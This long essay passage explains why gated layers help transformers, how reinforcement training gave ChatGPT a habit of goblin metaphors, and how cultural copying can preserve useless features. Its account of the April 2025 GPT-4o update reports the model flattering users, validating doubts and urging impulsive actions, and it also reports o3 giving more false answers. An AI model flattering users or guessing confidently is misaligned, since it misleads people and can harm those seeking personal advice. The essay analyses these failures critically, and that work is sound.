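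This also evens out the speed at which different parts of the error shrink. The condition number of *K*, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures how much faster the fastest part shrinks than the slowest. The number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For *n* random examples, Lyu and colleagues proved that the condition number is of order *n*/*d* without the gate and *n*/*d*² with it. They also found that gates lowered the condition number in an image transformer and in GPT-2, an early language model. In small networks, the ungated version sometimes learned faster at first and then fell behind, as their theory predicts.

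Gated and ungated models with the same training loss did about equally well on new data, so there was no sign that gates help a network generalize.

The two accounts can both be true, because Queiruga's is about the smallest error a layer can reach and Lyu and colleagues' is about how quickly it gets there. But they predict different results for very long training. If gates only speed up learning, ungated models should eventually catch up, while a better fit would leave a permanent gap. In Shazeer's runs, SwiGLU's lead over ReLU shrank from 0.053 to 0.041 as training continued. That agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account, but two measurements are too few to tell where the gap would have settled.

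### Limiting the gate's output

The quadratic growth that may make gates useful also causes trouble. A gate input of 10 and a value of 15 give an output of about 150, and doubling both gives about 600. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) blame this growth for extreme values that destabilise training, especially when computers store numbers with few digits to save memory.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes such a failure in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word fragment through only a few of many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts. Some experts failed when their largest gate inputs and largest values fell on the same units and were multiplied together, although neither the gate inputs nor the values were unusually large overall. The developers responded by clipping the outputs.

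*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar remedy, which OpenAI had used earlier. DeepSeek's engineers kept the values between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no unit's output could exceed about 100 in magnitude. They found by experiment that this made training more stable without harming performance.

Jiang and colleagues designed a gate that grows more slowly than Swish. For an input of 100, it gives about 3.5, while Swish gives 100. In models with 26 to 368 million active parameters, the two designs had almost identical losses. In a larger model with 7.9 billion total parameters, the new gate scored highest on 13 of 17 benchmarks, often by less than a point.

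In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) tested a gate that rises to a peak at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. They trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes. The new gate's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's in the models with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher in those with 30 million.

Removing the gate's response to large positive inputs from finished SwiGLU models, without retraining, raised the loss from 3.55 to about 4.51 at 30 million parameters. Models trained without this response from the start did almost as well as models that had it, so the increase does not show that the response is essential. The finished models had apparently adapted to it during training.

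### Models that dropped the gate

Some developers have recently gone back to ungated layers. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model that uses an ungated function called xIELU, with hidden layers 1.5 times as wide to make up for the weights a gate would have added. Its developers tested their main design choices separately in models with 1.5 billion parameters, and xIELU was one of the two changes that helped most. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model whose experts use squared ReLU.

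Both functions contain a quadratic term. For positive inputs, the code in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration* (2024) calculates xIELU as a multiple of *x*² plus a multiple of *x*. This fits Queiruga's idea that the square matters more than the gate, although neither team says it chose its function for that reason.

Direct comparisons give conflicting results on whether a gate adds anything beyond the square. *ParGLU* (2026) reports a loss of 3.048 for squared ReLU and 3.064 for SwiGLU in a model with 75 million parameters. Layers that combined the two did better than either, reaching 3.019 at best, but each figure comes from a single run. *Training nGPT* (2026) finds a net advantage of 15–20% for SwiGLU over squared ReLU in much larger models, of up to 30 billion parameters, and the advantage seemed to widen with more computation. Queiruga's argument does not explain that advantage,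 since squared ReLU also produces pieces of parabolas.

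## Traits of chat models that training rewarded: creature metaphors and flattery

Engineers know when they add a gated layer to a network, even if they cannot explain why it helps, but training can give a chat model habits that no engineer chose or knew about. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits in ChatGPT, which tended to compare things to goblins and to flatter users. OpenAI's routine measurements did not detect either habit, and people found them by reading the answers.

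### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, including "ovens are filthy little goblins".

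A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, but it may still be rare. OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates, so it is unclear how often a typical user saw the word "goblin". Staff did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, both staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The ratio between the two rates is

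(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest. If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI reasoned, the mentions would have been more evenly spread.

The prompt partly explained the goblins, since asking for playful language encourages whimsical metaphors. But mentions of goblins also seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them.

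OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare the rewards that answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received in reinforcement learning with the rewards for answers to the same task without those words. The comparison was within tasks because some, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins and might also earn high scores for other reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

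A reward unaffected by creature words would favour the creature answers in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. The investigators picked out this signal after looking at others, which makes a striking result easier to find by accident. But they already had a reason to suspect the Nerdy training, so chance is still a poor explanation.

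The preference could have been weak, because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose one playful answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 5%. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 11 times as high, and more than one playful answer in 100 mentions a goblin. The riskier boat design disappeared from its fleet in the same gradual way.

### How the habit spread

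OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other answers. To find out why, it tracked how often the words occurred during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had tripled from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. Goblins would still be rare in ordinary answers, but the increase would no longer depend on the prompt.

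This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training that makes "goblin" more probable in Nerdy answers can also make it more probable in other answers, and nothing in the training rule prevents this.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train a model to reproduce example answers, some of them written by models. If an example contains "goblin", training can lower the model's loss by making that word more probable there, without any reward for using it. The model then uses the word more often, and engineers may collect some of its answers as examples for later training. Successive models thus resemble a transmission chain, with each learning partly from an earlier model's answers.

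When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how many of the examples derived from answers scored highly by the Nerdy reward, or estimate how much of the spread came through shared parameters and how much through reused answers.

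OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The drop is weak evidence about training, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and retiring it would remove many of them even if the model didn't change. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered a Nerdy personality.

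Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against them, which suppresses the words but leaves the tendency in the model's parameters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction became public because OpenAI had posted Codex's files on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published its explanation the day after Wired first wrote about the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

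### Hitchhiking on playfulness

Creature metaphors are best classed as a hitchhiking feature. OpenAI wanted the reward to select playful, nerdy answers, and goblins came with the playfulness, just as the thickness of the uncle's bow came with its better plait. This classification fits best for answers given without the Nerdy prompt, because the Nerdy reward never applied to them. If OpenAI's account is right, goblins spread to those answers as a side effect of changes that training made for another purpose.

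For Nerdy answers the case is less clear. The reward may have favoured a playful style in which goblins were incidental, or it may have favoured the creature words themselves. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which is compatible with both. An experimenter could take a playful Nerdy answer, replace "goblin" with an equally playful word and score it again. If the score fell, the goblin was earning part of the reward and was not merely a passenger. OpenAI reports no test of this kind. (A later section takes up whether a trait like this has a function at all.)

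OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures over other kinds of joke. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the responses, but OpenAI's report does not mention them, and another model could have given the scores. If people gave them, the preference for goblins may reflect their sense of humour, while a scoring model might have acquired an odd preference in its own training.

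OpenAI also doesn't report the average difference in scores. A reward could score responses with creatures higher in three-quarters of the datasets by a tiny margin or a large one, and the habit would grow much faster if the margin were large.

The published evidence that the Nerdy reward was the cause is good but circumstantial, and OpenAI writes only that it "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training. The most useful missing evidence is an ablation, in which OpenAI would train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward and count how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a drop in goblin mentions in later models would not show which change caused it.

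### The GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious trait in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. After an update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice.

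OpenAI published two explanations within days of withdrawing the update. In the first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. Sycophancy is researchers' usual term for flattery and excessive agreement by a model.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), treated feedback as one of several possible causes. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI tested such changes separately and then merged them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have produced the flattery.

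One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of all three.

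| Weights in the total reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% main, 20% one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% main, 20% each new signal | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested each new signal separately would find that the honest answer still scored higher, but when both are used the flattering answer scores higher and training makes it more probable. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used or said how many of the changes affected the rewards, so the actual interaction may have been different. Memory, for instance, could increase flattery without changing the reward. OpenAI had seen it worsen flattery in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

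### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. It ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and other areas, which it describes as a proxy for a model's usefulness. Safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of ordinary users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing one. Experienced staff also talked to the new model in what they called "vibe checks".

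The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but no test before release measured it.

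OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and an unease that the testers could not quantify. It released the model because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI knew that the scores had held up and that users approved of the update as a whole, but it did not know which behaviour they approved of. They might have liked the flattery, the better use of memory, the fresher information or some mixture, and a thumbs-up applies to a whole answer and records no reason. Cremonese violin makers who listened for louder instruments faced the same difficulty. A higher score does not even prove that the reward carried useful information, since some models have improved on random rewards, as a later section describes.

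The approval was also a proxy, since someone who gets encouragement for a rash decision may press thumbs-up long before finding out how it turns out. Henrich's imaginary mother made a similar mistake when she judged manioc by its immediate taste. OpenAI's first account fits this comparison, because the company blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

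Even afterwards, OpenAI did not show that flattery had raised the A/B results. Its explanation was about training: user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Testing directly whether flattery raised the A/B results would have required comparing two versions that differed only in how much they flattered people.

The testers turned out to be right, and OpenAI concluded that it should give more weight to such judgements. One case is limited support for that policy. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier models that caused no trouble, so readers cannot tell how reliable their unease usually is. A stronger reason to take it seriously is that the testers were reading the answers themselves and could react to a problem that nobody had yet written a test for.

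OpenAI watched how people used the new version of GPT-4o for two days after its release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back future models that had problems with personality or honesty, even if their A/B test results were good.

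### Tracing a word and tracing a tone

The two investigations had different strengths.

| | Creature metaphors | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Users' complaints and a researcher's own conversations | Testers' unease before release, then feedback and usage after it |
| Method of tracing | Counting words and comparing rewards on the same tasks | Reviewing what had changed in the update |
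| Proposed cause | A reward for one personality, followed by spread | Several changes that together weakened the main reward |
| Remedy | Ending the personality and its reward, filtering data, adding an instruction | Changing the system prompt, then restoring the old model |

Goblins were easier to trace than flattery because a computer can count a word. Staff could measure its use by personality, model and reward signal. Flattery has no fixed vocabulary, so measuring it requires a judgement about each answer. "That is an excellent plan" may be flattery or a fair opinion, depending on the plan. This is probably one reason OpenAI supported its account of the goblins with figures but offered little more than a list of changes for the flattery. It also had months to study the goblins, whereas it published its second account of the flattery only a week after completing the rollout.

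Flattery was easier to remove than the goblins. It became noticeably worse with one update, and OpenAI still had the previous version. The goblins had become more common over several releases and had entered the data for the next model, so OpenAI had no equally simple way to undo the change. They were also mostly harmless, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

Restoring the old GPT-4o reversed every change in the update, useful or not, so it did not show which one had caused the flattery. Finding the cause would require reintroducing the changes one by one and in combination, and OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

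### Other habits, with and without a known cause

Developers have also reported traits without tracing them to a reward. One example involves o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that works through problems in writing before answering. OpenAI's system card for o3, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results for PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor o1, but its rate of false answers was 33%, about twice o1's 16%.

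OpenAI observed that o3 tended to make more claims overall, and so made more true ones and more false ones. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 avoided a definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to only about 8%. The extra questions o3 attempted would then have added more errors than correct answers. Rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones would encourage guessing, but OpenAI did not report testing whether this caused the trait and wrote that "more research is needed to understand the cause".

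A stranger habit appeared in Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as that they had complete freedom. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of these 30-turn conversations, about 96 times each on average. The copies usually moved from philosophy to profuse thanks, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, blank messages or emojis, including 2,725 spiral emojis in one conversation.

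Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to fall into from different starting points. It wrote that the pattern had "emerged without intentional training". The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. Length seems to have mattered, because when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the state.

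Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which compares several generations of the company's models in similar conversations, shows that the habit later disappeared. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none between models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly dwindled to single emojis, while 55% of those between copies of Mythos Preview ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

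Anthropic does not explain why the bliss state appeared or why it disappeared. Training may have rewarded warmth and curiosity in answers to people, and two copies talking to each other may have kept amplifying both. The state would then be a by-product of reward, like the goblins outside the Nerdy personality, but nobody has published a test of this explanation. Training could have rewarded the behavior accidentally even if nobody intended it to. The disappearance does not show what removed the habit, because successive models differ in many ways at once.

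Mythos Preview also has verbal habits. Users noticed that it often used "wedge", "belt and suspenders" and Commonwealth spellings. It also brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. Anthropic reports these observations without counts or a cause. The evidence about goblins was at roughly the same stage when a researcher first asked colleagues to look for them.

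Anthropic partly traced another habit. Mythos Preview often expresses uncertainty about whether it has experiences, even when nobody has asked, and this was the most common main topic in conversations between its copies. Using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, researchers often traced these statements to data about the model's character, especially data on uncertainty about consciousness. Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, raises the same uncertainties. The general source is therefore fairly clear, but Anthropic considers the model's attraction to the topic excessive and does not explain why training made it so strong.

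The oddest language occurs in the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Sometimes the model works toward one word or number but writes a different one, notes the mistake, tries again and repeats the error. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing", and the language sometimes reads as angry or distressed. The model usually recovers, but occasionally it returns an empty answer. Anthropic found thrashing in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, a rate about 70% lower than for Claude Opus 4.6.

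Anthropic first attributed thrashing to wrong labels on some training answers. If the correct result is 24 but the answer key gives 48, training rewards the model for writing 48 even when its reasoning leads to 24. Researchers then saw thrashing over variable names in code, which an answer key could not have got wrong. Anthropic now suggests that the model has memorised certain sequences of text, which can override the result of its reasoning. This explanation covers more of the examples, but the system card reports no experiment that tests it. Wrong labels may still account for some cases, though Anthropic does not estimate how many.

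## When copying keeps features that do not work

Goblin metaphors persisted through several versions of ChatGPT, although nothing suggests that they improved its answers. Persistence is stronger evidence that a feature is useful when useless features usually disappear. Suppose that 90% of useful features survive a century of copying. If 10% of useless ones also survive, survival multiplies the odds that a feature is useful by nine. If 80% of useless ones survive, it raises those odds by only an eighth.

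### Copying losses and the number of learners

Useful features can also disappear. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how a group gains or loses a skill. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment. In each round of copying, the group's average skill changes by

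−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, and *β* measures how much people's attempts vary. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve, a Gumbel distribution, that Henrich used for the attempts.

On average, the best of *N* learners is *β* ln *N* above the group's average. The typical copy is *α* worse than the best learner's work, but a few unusually good attempts raise the average copy by 0.577*β*. If *α* is 5 and *β* is 1, the average copy is about 4.42 points worse than the original. In a group of 83, the best learner is also about 4.42 points above average, so skill stays level. It grows in larger groups and declines in smaller ones.

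Harder skills need more learners to keep improving. If *α* is 8 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 83 to about 1,670. Suppose a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000. The easier skill still improves by about 2.5 points a round, but the harder one goes from gaining 0.9 points a round to losing 0.5. A shrinking group can therefore keep improving its simple tools while it loses its complex ones.

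The model implies that persistence is better evidence that a feature works when the feature is hard to copy. Copying errors would soon spoil a difficult technique unless people kept choosing good examples of it, though they might choose them for beauty rather than performance. A step that anyone can copy perfectly can last indefinitely without such selection, whether or not it does anything.

Learners must also be able to recognise who is best. If they copy people at random, the average change is the same as for *N* = 1, however large the group. With *α* at 5 and *β* at 1, that is a loss of 4.42 points every round.

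### The Tasmanian evidence

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. Seven thousand years ago, people at a site called Rocky Cape left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model's prediction about simple skills.

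Other researchers think Tasmanians gave up some of these things for good reasons. Grease and ochre may have protected them from the cold better than clothing did, and seals and seabirds may have made fishing unnecessary. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, hunted seals too, in a similar but colder climate, yet they fished with nets and spears, made bone tools and sewed clothes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

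The comparison weakens the climate explanation, but it is weaker evidence that population size was the cause, because the Fuegians also differed from the Tasmanians in other ways. Some of the losses are also uncertain. The old fish bones may have come from seals' stomachs, in which case Tasmanians might never have fished. Critics have since argued that population size does not explain changes of this kind in the archaeological record. Defenders reply that the critics ignored research linking population size to rates of innovation.

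Henrich had no measurements of *α* or *β* for any Tasmanian tool and hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate them. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether his estimate of about 800 learners at European contact was above or below the threshold for a given craft. In his model, a useful skill could disappear this way, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that it was useless.

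### Remedies that spread because they fail

Recognising the best performer is especially hard in medicine, because patients often recover without help. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models what happens when sick people copy remedies without knowing whether they worked for others. In the model, people abandon a remedy sooner if it seems to fail. But a remedy that fails also keeps them ill for longer, and they go on using it where others can see and copy it.

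In the simplest version, people demonstrate a remedy only while they are ill. Leaving out deaths, the average number of people each user converts is

converts = *c* / (*r* + *a*)

where *c* is the number of converts a user makes per year of illness, *r* is the yearly rate of recovery and *a* is the yearly rate of abandonment. Tanaka and colleagues set *c* at 12 and assumed that an untreated illness lasts two months on average, which makes *r* equal to 6. The other rates in this table are invented.

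| Remedy | Recovery rate | Abandonment rate | Converts while ill | Converts if healthy users also make one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Useless | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Effective | 12 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 2.9 |

The useless remedy spreads and the effective one dies out, even though users abandon the useless one four times as readily. The harmful remedy spreads fastest. This order reverses if people keep using and displaying a remedy after they recover, because users of the effective remedy recover sooner and are less likely to abandon it. Recurring illness usually favours effective remedies too, because their users get more than one chance to display them.

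A remedy can also die out by chance. In this example, one that averages 1.5 converts still has a two-in-three chance of dying out if it starts with one person, because the first few users may convert nobody. Tanaka and colleagues point out that even highly effective innovations can easily disappear this way.

These results depend on people copying remedies in proportion to how often they see them. The evidence for this comes from pottery designs, baby names and dog breeds, not from medicine. If sick people could tell which remedies worked for their neighbours, only effective ones would spread. The model therefore shows that failure can help a remedy spread, but not how many real remedies spread this way. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* points to a different cause, biased feedback. For example, if people who recover talk about a remedy more than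 people who don't recover, its reputation will be better than it deserves.

Tanaka and colleagues expect fewer useless practices in tool use and food gathering, where an observer can see the catch or the harvest. By that reasoning, the persistence of a fishing spear is better evidence that it works than that of a snakebite cure. Food processing can fall in between, because a neighbour can taste whether cassava bread is good but cannot see whether it is slowly poisoning the family.

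### Copying steps that do nothing

People also copy useless steps when they could see that the steps do nothing. Psychologists study this behaviour, called overimitation, with puzzle boxes. In *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, an object with a sticker inside hangs in a wooden box. To get it, a child must open the doors at the top, release the hooks that hold the object, and open the doors at the bottom. The demonstrator also performs one unnecessary action.

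Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared how children and chimpanzees copy such demonstrations. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* summarises their finding that children copy all the actions, including plainly irrelevant ones, while chimpanzees do not. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a pin 161 times after a demonstration, although the pin had no function.

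Adults also copy unnecessary actions. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a puzzle box among the public exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. Someone posing as a visitor opened it using both necessary and unnecessary actions. Most of the children and adults who watched included every unnecessary action when they later tried the box themselves, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had offered to teach them.

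Lyons and colleagues explained overimitation as a mistake about causes, in which children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions are necessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* tested this using familiar objects, whose workings children should understand. Even so, 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who copied the action rated it as sillier than those who did not. They gave the ratings afterwards, so some may have realised that the action was silly only after copying it. But confusion alone does not easily explain the increase with age, which suggests that children also copy for social reasons.

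Confusion may still contribute to children's copying of useless actions. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied a useless action less often when the demonstrator used one tool for it and another for the useful action. Using the same tool for both may make the useless action look like part of the solution.

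Whatever its cause, the habit can be a sensible policy for people who cannot judge each step. Suppose a step takes one unit of effort, and leaving it out does harm equal to 100 units if the step matters. Dropping the step is worthwhile only if the chance that it matters is below 1%. A cook who follows this policy will keep both the last night of soaking cassava and any ritual that came with the recipe.

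If people copy every step of a recipe equally faithfully, its persistence is evidence about the recipe as a whole. If families who used it stayed healthier than their neighbours, some part of it probably works. But useless steps then survive as often as useful ones, so the survival of one particular step does not show that it is useful.

### Spices and infection

Cuisines in hot countries tend to use more spices, and many spices can kill microbes in the laboratory. Henrich and others have taken the pattern as evidence that cultural evolution favoured spicy food because it protected people from infection.

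Bromham and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 and found little evidence for it. The main problem, as *Neighbours and relatives* explains, is that neighbouring countries tend to have similar food, climates, wealth and health. These similarities can produce the observed correlations between spice use and temperature, parasites and foodborne disease, even if spices prevent no infections.

This can be very misleading. In an extreme case, ten hot countries might inherit one spicy cuisine and ten cold countries one mild cuisine. If each country had developed its cooking independently, with an even chance of spicy or mild food, such a perfect match between climate and spice would arise by chance about once in a million times. With only two cuisines to place in two regions, it would happen half the time. Rogers and Ehrlich faced a similar lack of independence when they compared pairs of Polynesian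 islands.

The test does not show that spices are useless against infection. *Neighbours and relatives* notes that the number of spices in a recipe may be a poor measure of protection, since a lot of chilli could do more than small amounts of many spices. The records of foodborne illness may also miss some infections. A better test would compare illness among people who eat the same food with and without spices.

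Researchers have also examined whether eating spices helps prevent cancer. *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* compared spice use with rates of digestive system cancers in 36 countries and found no relationship for almost all of these cancers. People may simply like spices, or use them because they are available. The case is a reason not to assume that a widespread custom has a hidden purpose, since a plausible benefit is easier to imagine than to establish.

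### Rebuilding the transformer's modifications

Machine-learning engineers can test an inherited feature by ablation. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer this way. They rebuilt all of them in one program, kept the training settings constant, and tried to match each version to the standard model in either number of parameters or amount of computation. They tested the versions on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation.

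Most of the Transformer changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small, such as gated layers and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the same codebase that the researchers used. Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, ended with a higher loss than the standard model (2.053 compared with 1.838), despite using almost four times as much computation.

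Some techniques could have failed because of bad settings. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265 after a short training run, worse than the standard model's 2.182 after the same short run. Programming errors could also have caused the failures, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

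Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements depend on details of the program or task in which their inventors found them. They added that few of the changes had become popular, which would be expected if the benefits did not transfer. That argument is weaker than their experiments, since good ideas can also fail to spread by chance. The success of gated layers is encouraging but not fully independent confirmation, because Shazeer, who first tested them in transformers, also worked on this study.

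*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 mostly newer changes. It scored models with 1.2 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that variation. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false success about 62% of the time. Only two changes passed a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons.

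One of these two, HybridNorm, normalizes some layers' inputs and other layers' outputs. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with it failed. The other, Softpick, sets below-average attention weights to zero, and models using it trained successfully at both sizes.

The paper's title may overstate the failure. Seven promising changes completed training at the larger size, and all seven scored 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points above the baseline. They shared a single baseline run, so an unusually low score in that run could have inflated all seven gains. Still, a change that misses the stricter threshold may have a real but small benefit.

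The follow-up also shows that a proxy metric can miss a failure. Replacing the usual attention calculation with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points. Engineers who looked only at the loss might have kept the sigmoid.

### Optimizers and untuned rivals

A new feature can also look good because the one it was compared with was badly set up. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, though researchers have often claimed that a replacement would train the models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, then compared them.

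No alternative trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast, so AdamW would need about 110 billion word fragments of training text to match their results with 100 billion. That advantage did not show up in the benchmark scores, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, a leading rival, averaged 66.98%.

Much of the advantage claimed for rival optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier studies had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast in a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate, which controls the step size. A rival that was twice as fast as the untuned version might therefore be no faster than the tuned one.

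Using the same settings for every optimizer also makes the comparison unfair, because the best settings can differ between optimizers. The best value for weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion. Early results can mislead as well, because some optimizers improve quickly and then stall, so the ranking partway through training can differ from the final one.

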